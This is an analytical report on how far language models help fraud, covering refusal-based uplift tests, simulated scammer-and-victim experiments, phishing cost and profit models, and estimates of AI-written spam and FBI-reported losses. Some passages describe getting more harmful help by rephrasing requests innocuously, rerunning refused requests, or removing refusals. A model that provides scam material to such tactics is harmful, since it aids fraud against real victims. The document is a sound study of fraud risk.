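| Score | Actionability | Share | Information access | Share |
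|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal or no better than a basic search | 67.5% |
| 3 | Tailored draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready-to-use material, or tools that do the work | 5.6% | Detailed guidance, or insights that are hard to find | 7.5% |

The conclusion of "relatively minimal uplift" fits the actionability scores better than the information scores. Nearly a third of the answers beat the search baseline, mostly by organising the information better. That could save a criminal some time, which is uplift even if the criminal learns nothing new.

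The actionability scale is also a poor measure of persuasiveness. Scores of 5 and 6 are for tools that carry out tasks, so a phishing email could hardly score above 4, no matter how many people it would fool.

### Why the scores varied

Two of the fourteen models had been retrained to remove their refusals. They scored 4 or more on actionability in 22.5% of answers, four times the overall rate. On information access, they scored 4 or more in 10.7% of answers, only slightly above the overall 7.5%. Removing the refusals made these small models more willing to write the material, but it couldn't give them knowledge they lacked.

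Larger and newer models did not consistently score higher, because the test measures both ability and willingness. A capable model that refuses gets a 1, so the overall figures depend on which models the researchers included. Claude models at various reasoning settings made up 17 of the 30 configurations listed in the paper, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest predicted scores when the requests sounded harmless. A sample that included more models with weak safeguards would probably have produced more usable answers.

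Models also gave more help when requests sounded harmless than when they stated a criminal purpose. Average scores were 0.86 points higher for actionability and 1.20 points higher for information access. Identity theft, which involved more technical requests, showed the largest difference. Its average actionability was 1.17 when the purpose was explicit, close to the score for refusing every request, and 1.89 when it wasn't. The gap was smaller for romance scams and CEO impersonation. A friendly message or a payment reminder can look the same whoever asked for it, and Mai and colleagues think legitimate requests are harder to tell from harmful ones in these categories.

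The averages also understate how much help a patient criminal could get. In one example, a model refused a request in one run but gave technical details when given the same request in another. A criminal can repeat a request and keep the useful answer. Mai and colleagues also expect that experts at getting around safeguards would get more help.

### The search baseline and the grader

The information scale includes the experts' estimate of what a web search would find, with a 2 meaning "equivalent to basic search results". The researchers call this an expert-calibrated proxy and list the lack of a real search comparison among the study's limitations. Experts know which terms to search for and which results to trust, but a novice might take much longer to find the same information. The proxy would then underestimate how much a model helps novices.

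The researchers chose GPT-4.1 as the grader after comparing its scores with those of human experts. On actionability, its agreement with the experts was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.85. On information access, it agreed with the experts (0.79) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.76). The paper's discussion of limitations describes agreement as weaker for information access, but these figures show the opposite.

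GPT-4.1's agreement with experts shows that it applied the scale roughly as they would, but not that high-scoring answers would work. One answer from a model without refusals scored 4 for actionability even though it advised the would-be romance scammer to be "authentic and honest" and not to create a fake persona.

### Letting one model deceive another

A simulated target lets researchers test a whole conversation without deceiving anyone. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, generated profiles of imaginary victims, with details such as occupation and interests. Each of five models tried to persuade a victim to do something unsafe, such as installing malware or revealing company secrets. The researchers used versions of Llama 3 without the usual safety training, so refusals would not hide what the models could do.

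A judge model assessed 250 conversations per attacker. Four people also rated ten conversations per attacker, without knowing which model had produced them, from 1 (very poor persuasion) to 5 (excellent). GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. These models are far weaker than those of December 2026, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The judge's persuasiveness scores correlated strongly with the human ratings (0.89), but the comparison covered only ten cases. The correlation could largely reflect agreement that Mixtral was unpersuasive, which would be weak evidence that the judge could distinguish between two good attackers. The human ratings also came from readers who were not the targets.

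Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already available to the public. Comparing several models as attackers against the same simulated victim is a reasonable way to investigate this marginal risk. But the test had no human attacker or template as a baseline, so it can't show how much any of the models would add to what a fraudster could do without a model.

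Meta's results are also a reason to doubt the rankings. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 succeeded in 24% of attempts and the much larger 405-billion-parameter version in 14%. If both faced the full 250 cases, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The larger model may have been worse at this task, but the 70B model also played the victim and judged the outcome. It may have been persuaded more easily by arguments like its own, or scored them more favorably. The test can't separate these explanations.

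### 18,648 simulated scams

A newer study, *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used eight models as both scammers and victims, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. It paired the models with each other and with themselves. They acted out ten types of fraud in English and Chinese, with at most ten turns per conversation. The attacking model reported the outcome, and two trained people checked every dialogue and corrected the result where necessary.

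The scammer succeeded in 5.4% of English dialogues and 4.1% of Chinese ones. The victim explicitly recognised the scam in about a third of the English dialogues and 38% of the Chinese ones. Most of the others either reached no clear result or broke down, usually because of a model's safety training. Breakdowns made up about 21% of English dialogues and 28% of Chinese ones, so the success rates partly reflect refusals. The researchers had already excluded OpenAI's GPT models because these models refused to begin.

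The success rate depended heavily on which model played the victim, even though every victim faced the same eight scammers.

| Model playing the victim | Scammer succeeded, English | Scammer succeeded, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 16.5% | 8.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 8.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| Grok 4 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| ERNIE 4.0 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| SparkDesk 3.5 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
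| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

In English, replacing DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen-Max as the victim would make the same scammers look 20 times as successful. The data don't show which of the eight models behaves most like a person. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their success rates to estimate how well real scams work, and they designed the study mainly to find patterns in the conversations. For example, the simulated victims often delayed when scammers pressured them to act quickly, and often asked for independent verification when scammers claimed authority.

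Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most successful scammer in English (14.5%), although it had been the least helpful model in the AI Security Institute's test. These results are compatible because the Institute's test asked for help with crimes, while the other test asked the model to play a part in an openly fictional exercise, with placeholders instead of real account details. A low score in the Institute's test may reflect good safeguards and be only weak evidence of how persuasive the model could be.

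### How far a simulated target resembles a person

A model playing a victim has no savings to lose. Yuan and colleagues print a successful dialogue in which the simulated victim agrees to make a small test deposit in an investment scheme. A person who agreed would still have to open a banking app and send the money. Models are also trained to be cooperative, which could make them easier to persuade than people.

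In other ways, a model playing the victim is harder to fool than a person. It reads every word of a message, while people skim their email thinking about something else. In their experiment on 101 volunteers, Heiding and colleagues also asked five models to identify the intention behind 20 phishing emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised all 20, including some that had fooled people and that the researchers considered hard to detect. If it had played the victim with the same vigilance, it would have rejected emails that worked on people. However, the researchers had asked it to look for bad intentions, and a model told only to act as an ordinary customer might be less suspicious.

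These errors can overstate or understate how easily real people are deceived, so researchers can't correct for them by always adjusting in the same direction. Their size probably also depends on the kind of fraud. Yuan and colleagues used one generic victim with no particular age, money worries or loneliness. Ten turns of conversation may be enough for a scam about a fake delivery problem, but romance-baiting relies on weeks of daily contact.

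Neither Wan and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tried the same attacks on people to check whether the simulated victims responded realistically. Until someone makes that comparison, simulated targets are more useful for showing what a model attempts than for estimating how often it would succeed against people.

### Ratings by people and models

Asking people to rate messages brings human judgement back into the test, even for messages that would be unethical to send. But raters asked to look for suspicious features pay more attention than someone clearing an inbox. Raters who aren't the recipient also can't check personal details, such as those in the emails based on Instagram posts.

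Model raters are even cheaper, but their mistakes can be harder to spot. In the experiment on imitating bloggers, the model judge accepted one method's imitations more often than the target's own posts. A researcher who tested only the imitations would not have discovered that the judge could not do the task.

A rating can still help researchers compare two versions of a message, as long as the rater's preferences match what recipients do. For example, a model judge might favor a long, polished message when a busy employee would respond to a short note. Researchers can check whether ratings match recipients' behavior only by using messages whose click rates they already know.

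### Which fraud tests developers still run

Developers usually publish their safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. The best-known fraud-like test in these cards is MakeMePay, which OpenAI (2025) described in the system card for GPT-4.5, released in February of that year. One model plays a con artist and tries to get a payment from a second model, which has just been awarded $100 and told to use it rationally. Each model playing the con artist had 1,000 conversations with GPT-4o, which played the second part.

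GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its conversations, more than any other model tested, but it often asked for only $2 or $3. Deep research, OpenAI's system for investigating questions online, was tested without web access and collected the most money, 21% of the total available. A criminal who phones each victim would care more about the amount collected than the number of payments.

The same card reports MakeMeSay, in which a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword while keeping it from noticing the manipulation. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time and deep research only 24%, less than GPT-4o itself. Deep research extracted the most money in the payment game but was among the weaker systems at this one, which suggests that the two games don't measure a single skill. OpenAI described both results as likely lower bounds on the models' abilities. That may be true of their ability to influence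 GPT-4o, but it doesn't follow that people would pay at least as often as GPT-4o did.

Both games belonged to OpenAI's persuasion category, in which the company rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk. Two months later, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* was the first under a new version of its safety framework. That version tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It no longer tracked persuasion, so MakeMePay lost its formal role in release decisions. Other researchers can still run *Make Me Pay*, a public version of the game that works with models from different companies. It runs on Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing software.

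Anthropic's recent tests mostly measure whether Claude will help someone misuse it. In some of them, a model plays the user seeking help rather than the victim. One such test of Claude Opus 4.7 involved a romance scam in which the requests gradually escalated. Across its tests of this kind, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 could generally recognize when a series of reasonable-looking requests was heading towards harm.

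In a related test, Claude controls a computer and is asked to carry out 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale. Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, refused 82.6% of them, up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 79.5%. These figures don't separate fraud from other abuse or show how well the models performed the tasks they accepted.

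Fraud seldom gets a heading in these documents. In a system card Anthropic published in June 2026, the chapters on harmful requests and on the misuse of agents have headings for child safety, elections and influence campaigns, among others, but none for fraud. Fraud may be included among the general harmful requests. The tests of influence campaigns have continued, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on them in the November card for Claude Fable 5.2. Influence campaigns aim to deceive the public on a large scale, so they may share some methods with fraud, but they can succeed without anyone sending money.

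### Why "minimal uplift" can coexist with high click rates

The AI Security Institute tested whether a criminal who asks a model for help would get it, and found that models gave little usable help. Other researchers started with finished, fully automated emails and tested whether people responded to them. In one experiment 54% of volunteers clicked, and in another 10% of university staff did. These results don't conflict, because a model that usually refuses could still write very effective emails when it agrees.

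The Institute's 5.6% is the share of answers that were good enough to use with little further work, whereas a click rate in a study with human targets is a share of recipients. A 5.6% rate is poor for someone who needs good advice at every stage of a crime, but a fraudster needs only one good generic email to contact 10,000 people. Personalised emails are different, because the model has to write a usable one for every recipient.

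The baselines also differ. The Institute's baseline was a web search, while the two click experiments compared one email with another. The click experiments also found no uplift in clicks when they compared automated emails with a skilled human writer's, but they did show that a model could save a lot of labour.

Organised fraudsters may already have the information they need, since scam compounds train their workers. Those workers described getting help from ChatGPT with tasks such as translation, which require no criminal expertise and which there is little reason for a model to refuse. A test of criminal advice could therefore miss much of what such a group gains. The Institute's finding is more relevant to a novice who asks a well-protected commercial model how to commit a fraud from start to finish.

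## How far do models lower the cost of fraud?

A skilled fraudster may gain from using a model even if it offers no useful advice and brings no more clicks, because it writes messages so cheaply. Tailoring a message by hand takes time, so it is profitable only when the target has enough money to lose. If tailoring costs a few cents, it becomes profitable to target people with much less money.

### The cost of an email and of a click

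At the German university, Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on researching 4,010 people and writing to each of them with small open-weight models. Web searches cost $20, and the rest is their estimate of the rent for one graphics card running for about 50 hours. Each email cost $0.03 and took 45 seconds, while the researcher who wrote by hand took seven minutes per email. The $120 excludes the web domains, the server that sent the emails and the work of building the system.

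Each handwritten email took the researcher seven minutes, which cost $3.50 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. About 24% of these emails got a click, so each click cost about $14.50. The automated emails cost $0.03 each and only 10% got a click, so each click cost about $0.30. A click therefore cost about 48 times as much with handwritten emails as with automated ones.

Suppose one click in 40 leads to a payment. Finding one paying victim would then cost about $580 with human-written emails or $12 with automated ones. A gang that expected to take $200 from each victim would lose money using the human writer but make money using the model. A model could therefore increase fraud even if it is less persuasive than a person.

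The saving depends on the wage and on how well the model's emails work. The table shows how many times cheaper it is to get a click with automated emails than with a human's, if the human's click rate stays at 24.2%.

| Human wage per hour | Human cost per click | Model's click rate 5% | 10% | 24.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $28.90 | 48 | 96 | 233 |
| $30 | $14.50 | 24 | 48 | 117 |
| $2.25 | $1.08 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 8.8 |
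| $0.50 | $0.24 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

If the human is paid $30 an hour, the automated emails would match the human's cost per click with a click rate of only 0.2%. At $2.25 an hour, roughly the global average wage, they would need a click rate of 2.8%. Below about $0.62 an hour, the human is cheaper at the click rates in the experiment. Insiders also told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model for conversations with victims.

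A generic email costs even less than an automated personal one. Among comparable staff at the university, personalisation added about 4.5 clicks per hundred emails, so each extra click cost roughly $0.67. Some frauds earn far too little to justify that. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) considers a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. Even if personalisation had multiplied the response by 4.5, it would have been profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email, and Czybik and colleagues' emails cost 1,500 times that much.

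The saving matters most for victims who are worth more than a spammer earns per email but less than a skilled writer's time costs. Until recently, researching these people individually was rarely worth the expense. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. At the German experiment's price, looking up a million people and writing to each would cost about $30,000.

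### The claim of 50 times more profit

In their paper on the 101 volunteers, Heiding and colleagues estimate profit as well as cost, and conclude that AI makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Their model calculates the expected profit from each target and divides it by the hours of human work:

**profit per target = (payoff × click rate × share of clicks that pay) − labour − fixed costs**

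| Input | Human experts | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Labour per target | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Fixed cost per email | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Payoff from a successful attack | $136 | $136 |
| Share of clicks that pay | 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9% | 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9% |
| Hourly wage | $34.55 (US) or $2.25 (global) | $34.55 (US) or $2.25 (global) |
| Building the system | – | $16,120 |

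The $136 is an industry estimate. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for the share of phishing clicks that lead to money, so they used rates from marketing. The lowest rate is for real estate and the highest is for food and drink. The wage is what the phisher could earn in another job, and the building cost is 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour.

The same system looks very different depending on whether it is measured by cost per click or by profit. The next table applies the global wage to these inputs and leaves out the cost of building the system.

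| Measure | Human experts | Fully automated | Advantage of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per click | $2.10 | $0.16 | 13 times cheaper |
| Profit per target, if 2.35% of clicks pay | $0.60 | $1.63 | 2.7 times higher |
| Profit per target, if 7.9% pay | $4.68 | $5.70 | 1.2 times higher |
| Profit per hour, if 2.35% pay | $1.20 | $98.00 | 82 times higher |
| Profit per hour, if 7.9% pay | $9.40 | $341.90 | 36 times higher |

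So a claim of 50 times more profit can only refer to profit per hour of work. The similarity to the 48-fold difference in cost per click at the German university is a coincidence.

Heiding and colleagues do not show how they arrived at 50 or say how large a campaign has to be. After subtracting the building cost, the ratio reaches 50 at about 25,000 targets with the global wage and the middle conversion rate. At the highest conversion rate, it never gets above 36. The experts lose money at the lowest rate, and at all three rates if they earn US wages, so there is no meaningful ratio in those cases.

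The result depends mostly on the labour times, which differ by a factor of 30: 30 minutes for the experts and one minute for the automated system. Both times are questionable. The paper describes the automated process as needing no human time for each email, so the one minute is a rough allowance, and halving it would double the profit per hour. The 30 minutes is a bigger problem because the experts wrote one email and sent it to all 24 people in their group, which works out to 75 seconds per person. With that figure and the highest conversion rate, the experts would make about $277 an hour, not far below the automated system's $342.

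Heiding and colleagues argue that a single email would work less well on a larger and more varied audience. That's reasonable, but an expert could still write one version for engineers and another for medical students without starting again for every recipient. The labour per target would probably be between 75 seconds and 30 minutes.

The paper also estimates how many targets the automated system needs to recover its building cost at the global wage: 2,832 at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle one and 45,860 at the lowest. These numbers follow from the inputs. The paper also claims that automation becomes more profitable than human experts at around 5,000 targets, whatever the conversion rate, but the inputs imply a point between 15,000 and 16,000, because the system saves only about a dollar per target when experts earn $2.25 an hour. However, one expert spending half an hour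 on each of 15,000 people would need almost four years.

The 54% click rate came from volunteers who had signed up to receive emails. At the 10% click rate from the German university, the system would need about 16,000 targets to break even at the highest conversion rate and 69,000 at the middle one. At the lowest conversion rate, it would lose money on every email.

### Costs after the click

Heiding and colleagues leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high, possibly by a lot. If 2.35% of clicks bring in $136 each, the average click is worth $3.20. That would pay for 85 minutes of work per click at the global wage, but less than six minutes at the US wage.

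Human work after the click also reduces the model's cost advantage. If every click at the German university had required half an hour of human follow-up at $30 an hour, each click would have cost about $29.50 with the handwritten emails and $15.30 with the automated ones. The handwritten emails would then have cost about twice as much per click, instead of 48 times as much.

Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that turning access into money is usually the hard part. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Cheaper emails don't help criminals recruit more money mules, the people who move stolen funds. Herley's 2010 paper argues that mass production drives down the price of whatever attackers steal, so cheaper emails may even lower the value of each stolen bank password.

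Large campaigns are also easier to notice. The spam filter at the German university caught almost none of the test emails, but Czybik and colleagues point out that it could have blocked them by sender name once somebody spotted the pattern. Having to keep replacing names and domains would add to a criminal's costs. Models also make screening cheaper. Heiding and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 emails with GPT-5, a 2025 model, costs $3.36. Even at their lowest conversion rate, screening would pay for itself if at least 0.69% of the emails were phishing.

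Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that writing is a small part of a phishing operation, which still needs infrastructure and expertise, so models that write emails do not meaningfully increase the number of people able to run one. This argument is persuasive for password theft, where most of the remaining work is technical or financial, but weaker for scams where most of it is conversation, which a model might also do.

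### Why scammers put most people off

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, tries to explain why scammers use a story that so many people recognise. On a website that catalogued scam emails promising a share of a fortune, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. The scammers made up the rest of the story, so they could surely have named a different country.

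Herley argues that sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. Someone who writes back for two weeks and then becomes suspicious has wasted the scammer's time. An absurd opening puts such people off before they reply, leaving mainly the most gullible.

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let G be the net gain from a victim who pays, C the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't, and d the share of people who would pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

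**d > C / (G + C)**

For example, if C is $20 and G is $2,000, about one person in 100 has to pay. If a model reduced C to $0.20, one in 10,000 would be enough. The scammer could then profitably send a more believable email. Herley expected such an email to attract more people who would pay and more who wouldn't, and to reduce profit only because those who wouldn't pay take up so much time.

Cheap conversations would also help scammers who start with little money. In another of Herley's examples, a scammer finds one victim per thousand attempts on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none in the first thousand. A thousand failed attempts would cost $20,000 at $20 each, but only $200 at $0.20 each.

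There is little direct evidence for Herley's explanation. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley's paper counts the emails scammers send but has no data on which ones succeed. Beginners with few resources might send most of the Nigerian emails and rarely earn anything, while a smaller number of better emails make most of the money. In that case, the crude wording would be a weakness that a model could fix immediately, even if conversations stayed expensive.

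### Do models that hold conversations remove the constraint?

In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (April 2023) argued that tests of AI phishing emails were missing the main risk. They thought the labour of persuading people who reply limits scams, and that models would let one person with a laptop run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. They also expected scams in every language, but gave no figures for how much either change would save.

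Later evidence supports part of this prediction. A model from early 2025 kept up a week of texting, but none of the scam insiders reported a model handling the whole trust-building stage. The insiders named cost as the main obstacle, so cheaper models could take on that whole stage even if they were no more persuasive. A further price cut would hardly matter for emails, because it could save at most $0.30 per click.

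Automating the conversation might also just move the bottleneck to the senior workers who ask for the money. If a model gained the trust of thousands of people who would never invest, those workers would face the same problem as Herley's scammer, with too many prospects and no cheap way to tell which will pay.

A scammer who sends one email learns only who replied, while weeks of chat can reveal a person's savings, debts and willingness to do small favours. Herley also describes a catch-22 in which scammers need many victims to learn how to recognise the next one, but cannot find many until they have learned. A group running thousands of cheap conversations could collect examples of victims much faster.

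Cheaper conversations would weaken one of Herley's proposed defences, which is to waste scammers' time with people who reply but never pay. In one calculation, reducing the share of real victims from 1% to 0.1% cut the number of victims a scammer could profitably find by a factor of 45. The defence depends on each wasted conversation being expensive. If the cost of a false lead falls from $20 to $0.20, a scammer can afford 100 times as many.

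## How much real fraud already involves language models?

Language models produce text so cheaply that it would be surprising if criminals ignored them. The scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT at work, but the interviews don't show how common the practice is elsewhere. Broader evidence comes from the text of malicious emails, victims' complaints to the FBI, and investigations of individual campaigns.

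### Half of spam and a seventh of BEC emails

Wei Hao of Columbia University and colleagues estimate that language models were writing at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise (BEC) emails by April 2025. The security company Barracuda provided the emails they studied, which dated from February 2022 to April 2025. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, describes the study as the first academic work to quantify AI's role in spam and phishing.

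Nobody knows for certain who or what wrote a given email, so Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* assumes that people wrote everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A detector that labelled one of those older emails as AI-written was presumably wrong, so the researchers used those emails to measure how often it raised false alarms. They also tested it on emails they had generated with models to measure how often it missed AI text.

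These two error rates connect what a detector flags to the share that models really wrote:

**share flagged = (share written by models × detection rate) + (share written by people × false-alarm rate)**

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones (both rates are invented). If it flags 41% of this month's spam, models wrote roughly 51% of that spam. If it flags 12% of business email compromise (BEC) emails, models wrote roughly 14% of them.

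The calculation depends on the false-alarm rate staying the same after 2022. The rate could have risen if people picked up phrases from chatbots or started using software that corrects their grammar. If it had risen to 5%, the same flags would mean that models wrote 48% of the spam but only 9% of the BEC emails, so the BEC estimate is much more sensitive to this kind of error. Hao and colleagues ran three detectors and based their estimates on the most precise one. All three showed a steady increase after ChatGPT's release, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

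The 51% is also a share of emails, so it doesn't measure how many criminals use language models. Greenberg, in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, reports that the AI share of spam rose continually until early 2024, jumped in March 2024, and fluctuated from July 2024. Thousands of spammers adopting a model in the same month could have caused the jump, but so could a few very large senders.

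The 51% figure also doesn't measure a share of fraud, because spam includes unwanted advertising as well as scams. Some news coverage overstated the study's result. The headline of TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* says that AI generates "almost all of your junk mail", although the article itself gives 51%.

The dataset also includes only emails that Barracuda detected, so the true share of AI-written emails is higher than measured if they evade filters more often than human-written ones, and lower if they evade them less often. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the study provides little evidence about languages that fraudsters previously struggled to write, where a model might help them most.

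### Better grammar and the same tricks

Hao and colleagues also compared the emails their detectors flagged as AI-written with the rest. The flagged emails were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language. They did not differ significantly in how much they pressed the reader to act at once. Barracuda concludes that attackers mainly use AI to refine their emails, and possibly their English, rather than to change their tactics.

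The word "generated" is a little misleading here. If a scammer writes a crude draft and asks a model to correct it, a detector may flag the resulting email even though the story and the request are the scammer's own.

Some of the spam emails were reworded versions of each other. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send two versions of an advertisement and keep the one that gets more responses. But we can't tell from the wording alone whether attackers tracked which version worked. They may only have wanted emails different enough to get past filters that look for repeated text. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao said that attackers were mainly using AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors.

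If the variations do get more emails delivered, most of the click experiments could not have detected this form of uplift, because they bypassed spam filters.

### The search for newer estimates

By December 2026 these estimates were 20 months old, and models had improved a lot since then. Barracuda was still promoting the April 2025 figure in February 2026, when it publicised an MIT Technology Review article that quoted the figure. Newer counts of malicious email mostly measure other things. Barracuda's 2026 threat report, for example, analysed 3.1 billion emails from a single month but focused on how attackers deliver malicious links and files.

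*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails reported between June 2025 and June 2026. The collection was ideal for a new estimate of how many phishing emails are written by language models, but the study examined each email's theme, the action it asked for and the organisation it impersonated, not who or what had written it. The results do suggest that the basic approach has changed little. Although no theme made up more than 21.3% of the emails, 73% asked the reader to open a link.

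A model has even less to improve in the emails that start a BEC fraud. In its review of April to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) found that 87–92% of first messages were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?", and only 3–8% asked for a particular payment or document. A detector has almost no text to analyze in a message that short. If criminals use a model mainly to answer the people who reply, a study of opening messages would miss it.

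### What victims told the FBI

Complaints to the FBI come from people who noticed a crime and usually lost money, so they reflect actual harm more closely than intercepted emails do. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* was the first with a section on AI. It links 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses to AI, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall.

| Type of crime | All complaints | Related to AI | All losses | Losses related to AI |
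|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.65 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19.0 million (2.0%) |
| BEC | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million (1.0%) |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 (0.8%) | $798 million | $7.1 million (0.9%) |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 (0.4%) | $216 million | $10.3 million (4.8%) |
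| All crimes | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.88 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |

The report defines a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A company that pays a false invoice can seldom tell whether a model wrote the email, and it has no reason to mention AI unless it suspects one did. If 14% of the BEC complaints had involved AI-written emails, the share Hao and colleagues estimated for April 2025, there would have been about 3,500 of them, compared with the 135 the FBI counted.

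The definition also includes cases where criminals used no AI. Microsoft (2026) describes scams that use the names of AI products as bait, including a ChatGPT-themed message in May 2026 that led to a page collecting credit card details. A victim who reported that message would probably mention ChatGPT, even if a person had written all of it. The same problem could affect investment fraud, which accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, because a fake investment in an AI company or an "AI trading system" would also count.

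The $893 million leaves out some AI-assisted fraud and includes some fraud without AI, and the FBI's tables don't show which error is larger. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling", which would be true if every complaint that mentioned AI involved a criminal using it. The FBI also takes the gap between the $632 million and the more than $8 billion in total investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Victims may well fail to notice AI, but the gap would be just as large if most of these scams didn't use it.

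The FBI's examples of AI-related complaints include cloned voices, fake celebrity videos and altered images as well as chatbots, so even a perfect count of these complaints would not measure how much fraud involves language models. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, accounted for over $5 million of the losses.

Losses in the 135 BEC complaints that mention AI averaged about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for BEC as a whole. This difference doesn't establish that AI makes the fraud more lucrative. A couple of very large cases could produce the higher average, and a company that lost millions to a fake video call is more likely to investigate and mention AI than one that lost $5,000 to an email.

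The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by type of crime is also incomplete. The listed complaints add up to only 13,496, which leaves out nearly 8,900. The main breakdown similarly leaves out about a quarter of all complaints, perhaps because nobody assigned them a type. The missing AI-related complaints involve about $95 million. Even if all of that were BEC, the AI-related share of BEC losses would be about 4% instead of 1%.

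In August 2026, the Consumer Federation of America put the cost of AI-enabled fraud much higher, at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026). The federation builds on the FBI's data and estimates that all online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion, 7.1 times the losses reported to the FBI. Multiplying the FBI's $893 million by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion, so the federation's estimate appears to be the FBI's figure scaled up for unreported crime. If so, it has the same problems with what counts as AI-related.

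### A million emails from fake executives

Investigations of single campaigns can provide more detail than these totals. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft detected more than a million emails that impersonated executives at the recipients' own companies. The sender asked accounts staff to approve a bank transfer of nearly $50,000 (Microsoft, 2026). Each email contained a fake invoice from the software company ServiceNow, with the target company's name on it. An invented exchange between the executive and ServiceNow's president appeared below the invoice. About 88% of the emails went to users in the United States.

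Microsoft inferred the use of AI mostly from the code that controls the emails' layout. Almost every section of the code had a descriptive comment, which is common in code written by models, and the templates were very uniform. Microsoft also points to long dashes and rows of equals signs, but programmers were using rows of equals signs to divide code long before ChatGPT, so those rows are weak evidence on their own. Microsoft acknowledges that its evidence doesn't establish how much of the campaign was AI-generated.

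A model may have written everything, or a person may have written the story and used a model only to lay out the invoice. The emails had flaws that would be surprising from a good 2026 model under close instruction. One subject line, as Microsoft prints it, contained "ACH Parment". In the invented exchange, the executive asked ServiceNow to send the invoice straight to the accounts staff, but the email then showed the executive forwarding it. A person could have made these mistakes, or a model could have made them and nobody checked its work.

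*Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) introduces the campaign as an example of criminals' increasing use of AI and repeats Microsoft's caveat only after the first paragraph.

The campaign's size is not evidence of AI either. On 1 June 2026, another group reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours. Some of its emails posed as a chief executive who wanted salary payments sent to a new bank account. Microsoft traced the messages to an ordinary Python script, which filled in names and addresses, as mail-merge software has done for decades, and sent the emails through Amazon's bulk email service. The group also tracked who opened each message to focus on those people. Microsoft attributes all this to automation and cites no sign of a language model.

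The invented conversation also predates 2026. Mimecast, another email security company, had already described a campaign with false email threads and fabricated approvals from chief executives. It too attributed the technique to AI, but a criminal with one good example could copy the format by hand.

Some other signs that companies rely on are even weaker. In an earlier analysis of malicious emails, Mimecast listed "I hope this message finds you well" as an indicator of AI in one email and "Hello!" as an indicator in another. People often used both before 2022. If such phrases became much more common after ChatGPT's release, that might help show that AI use had grown, but they can't show whether AI wrote a particular email.

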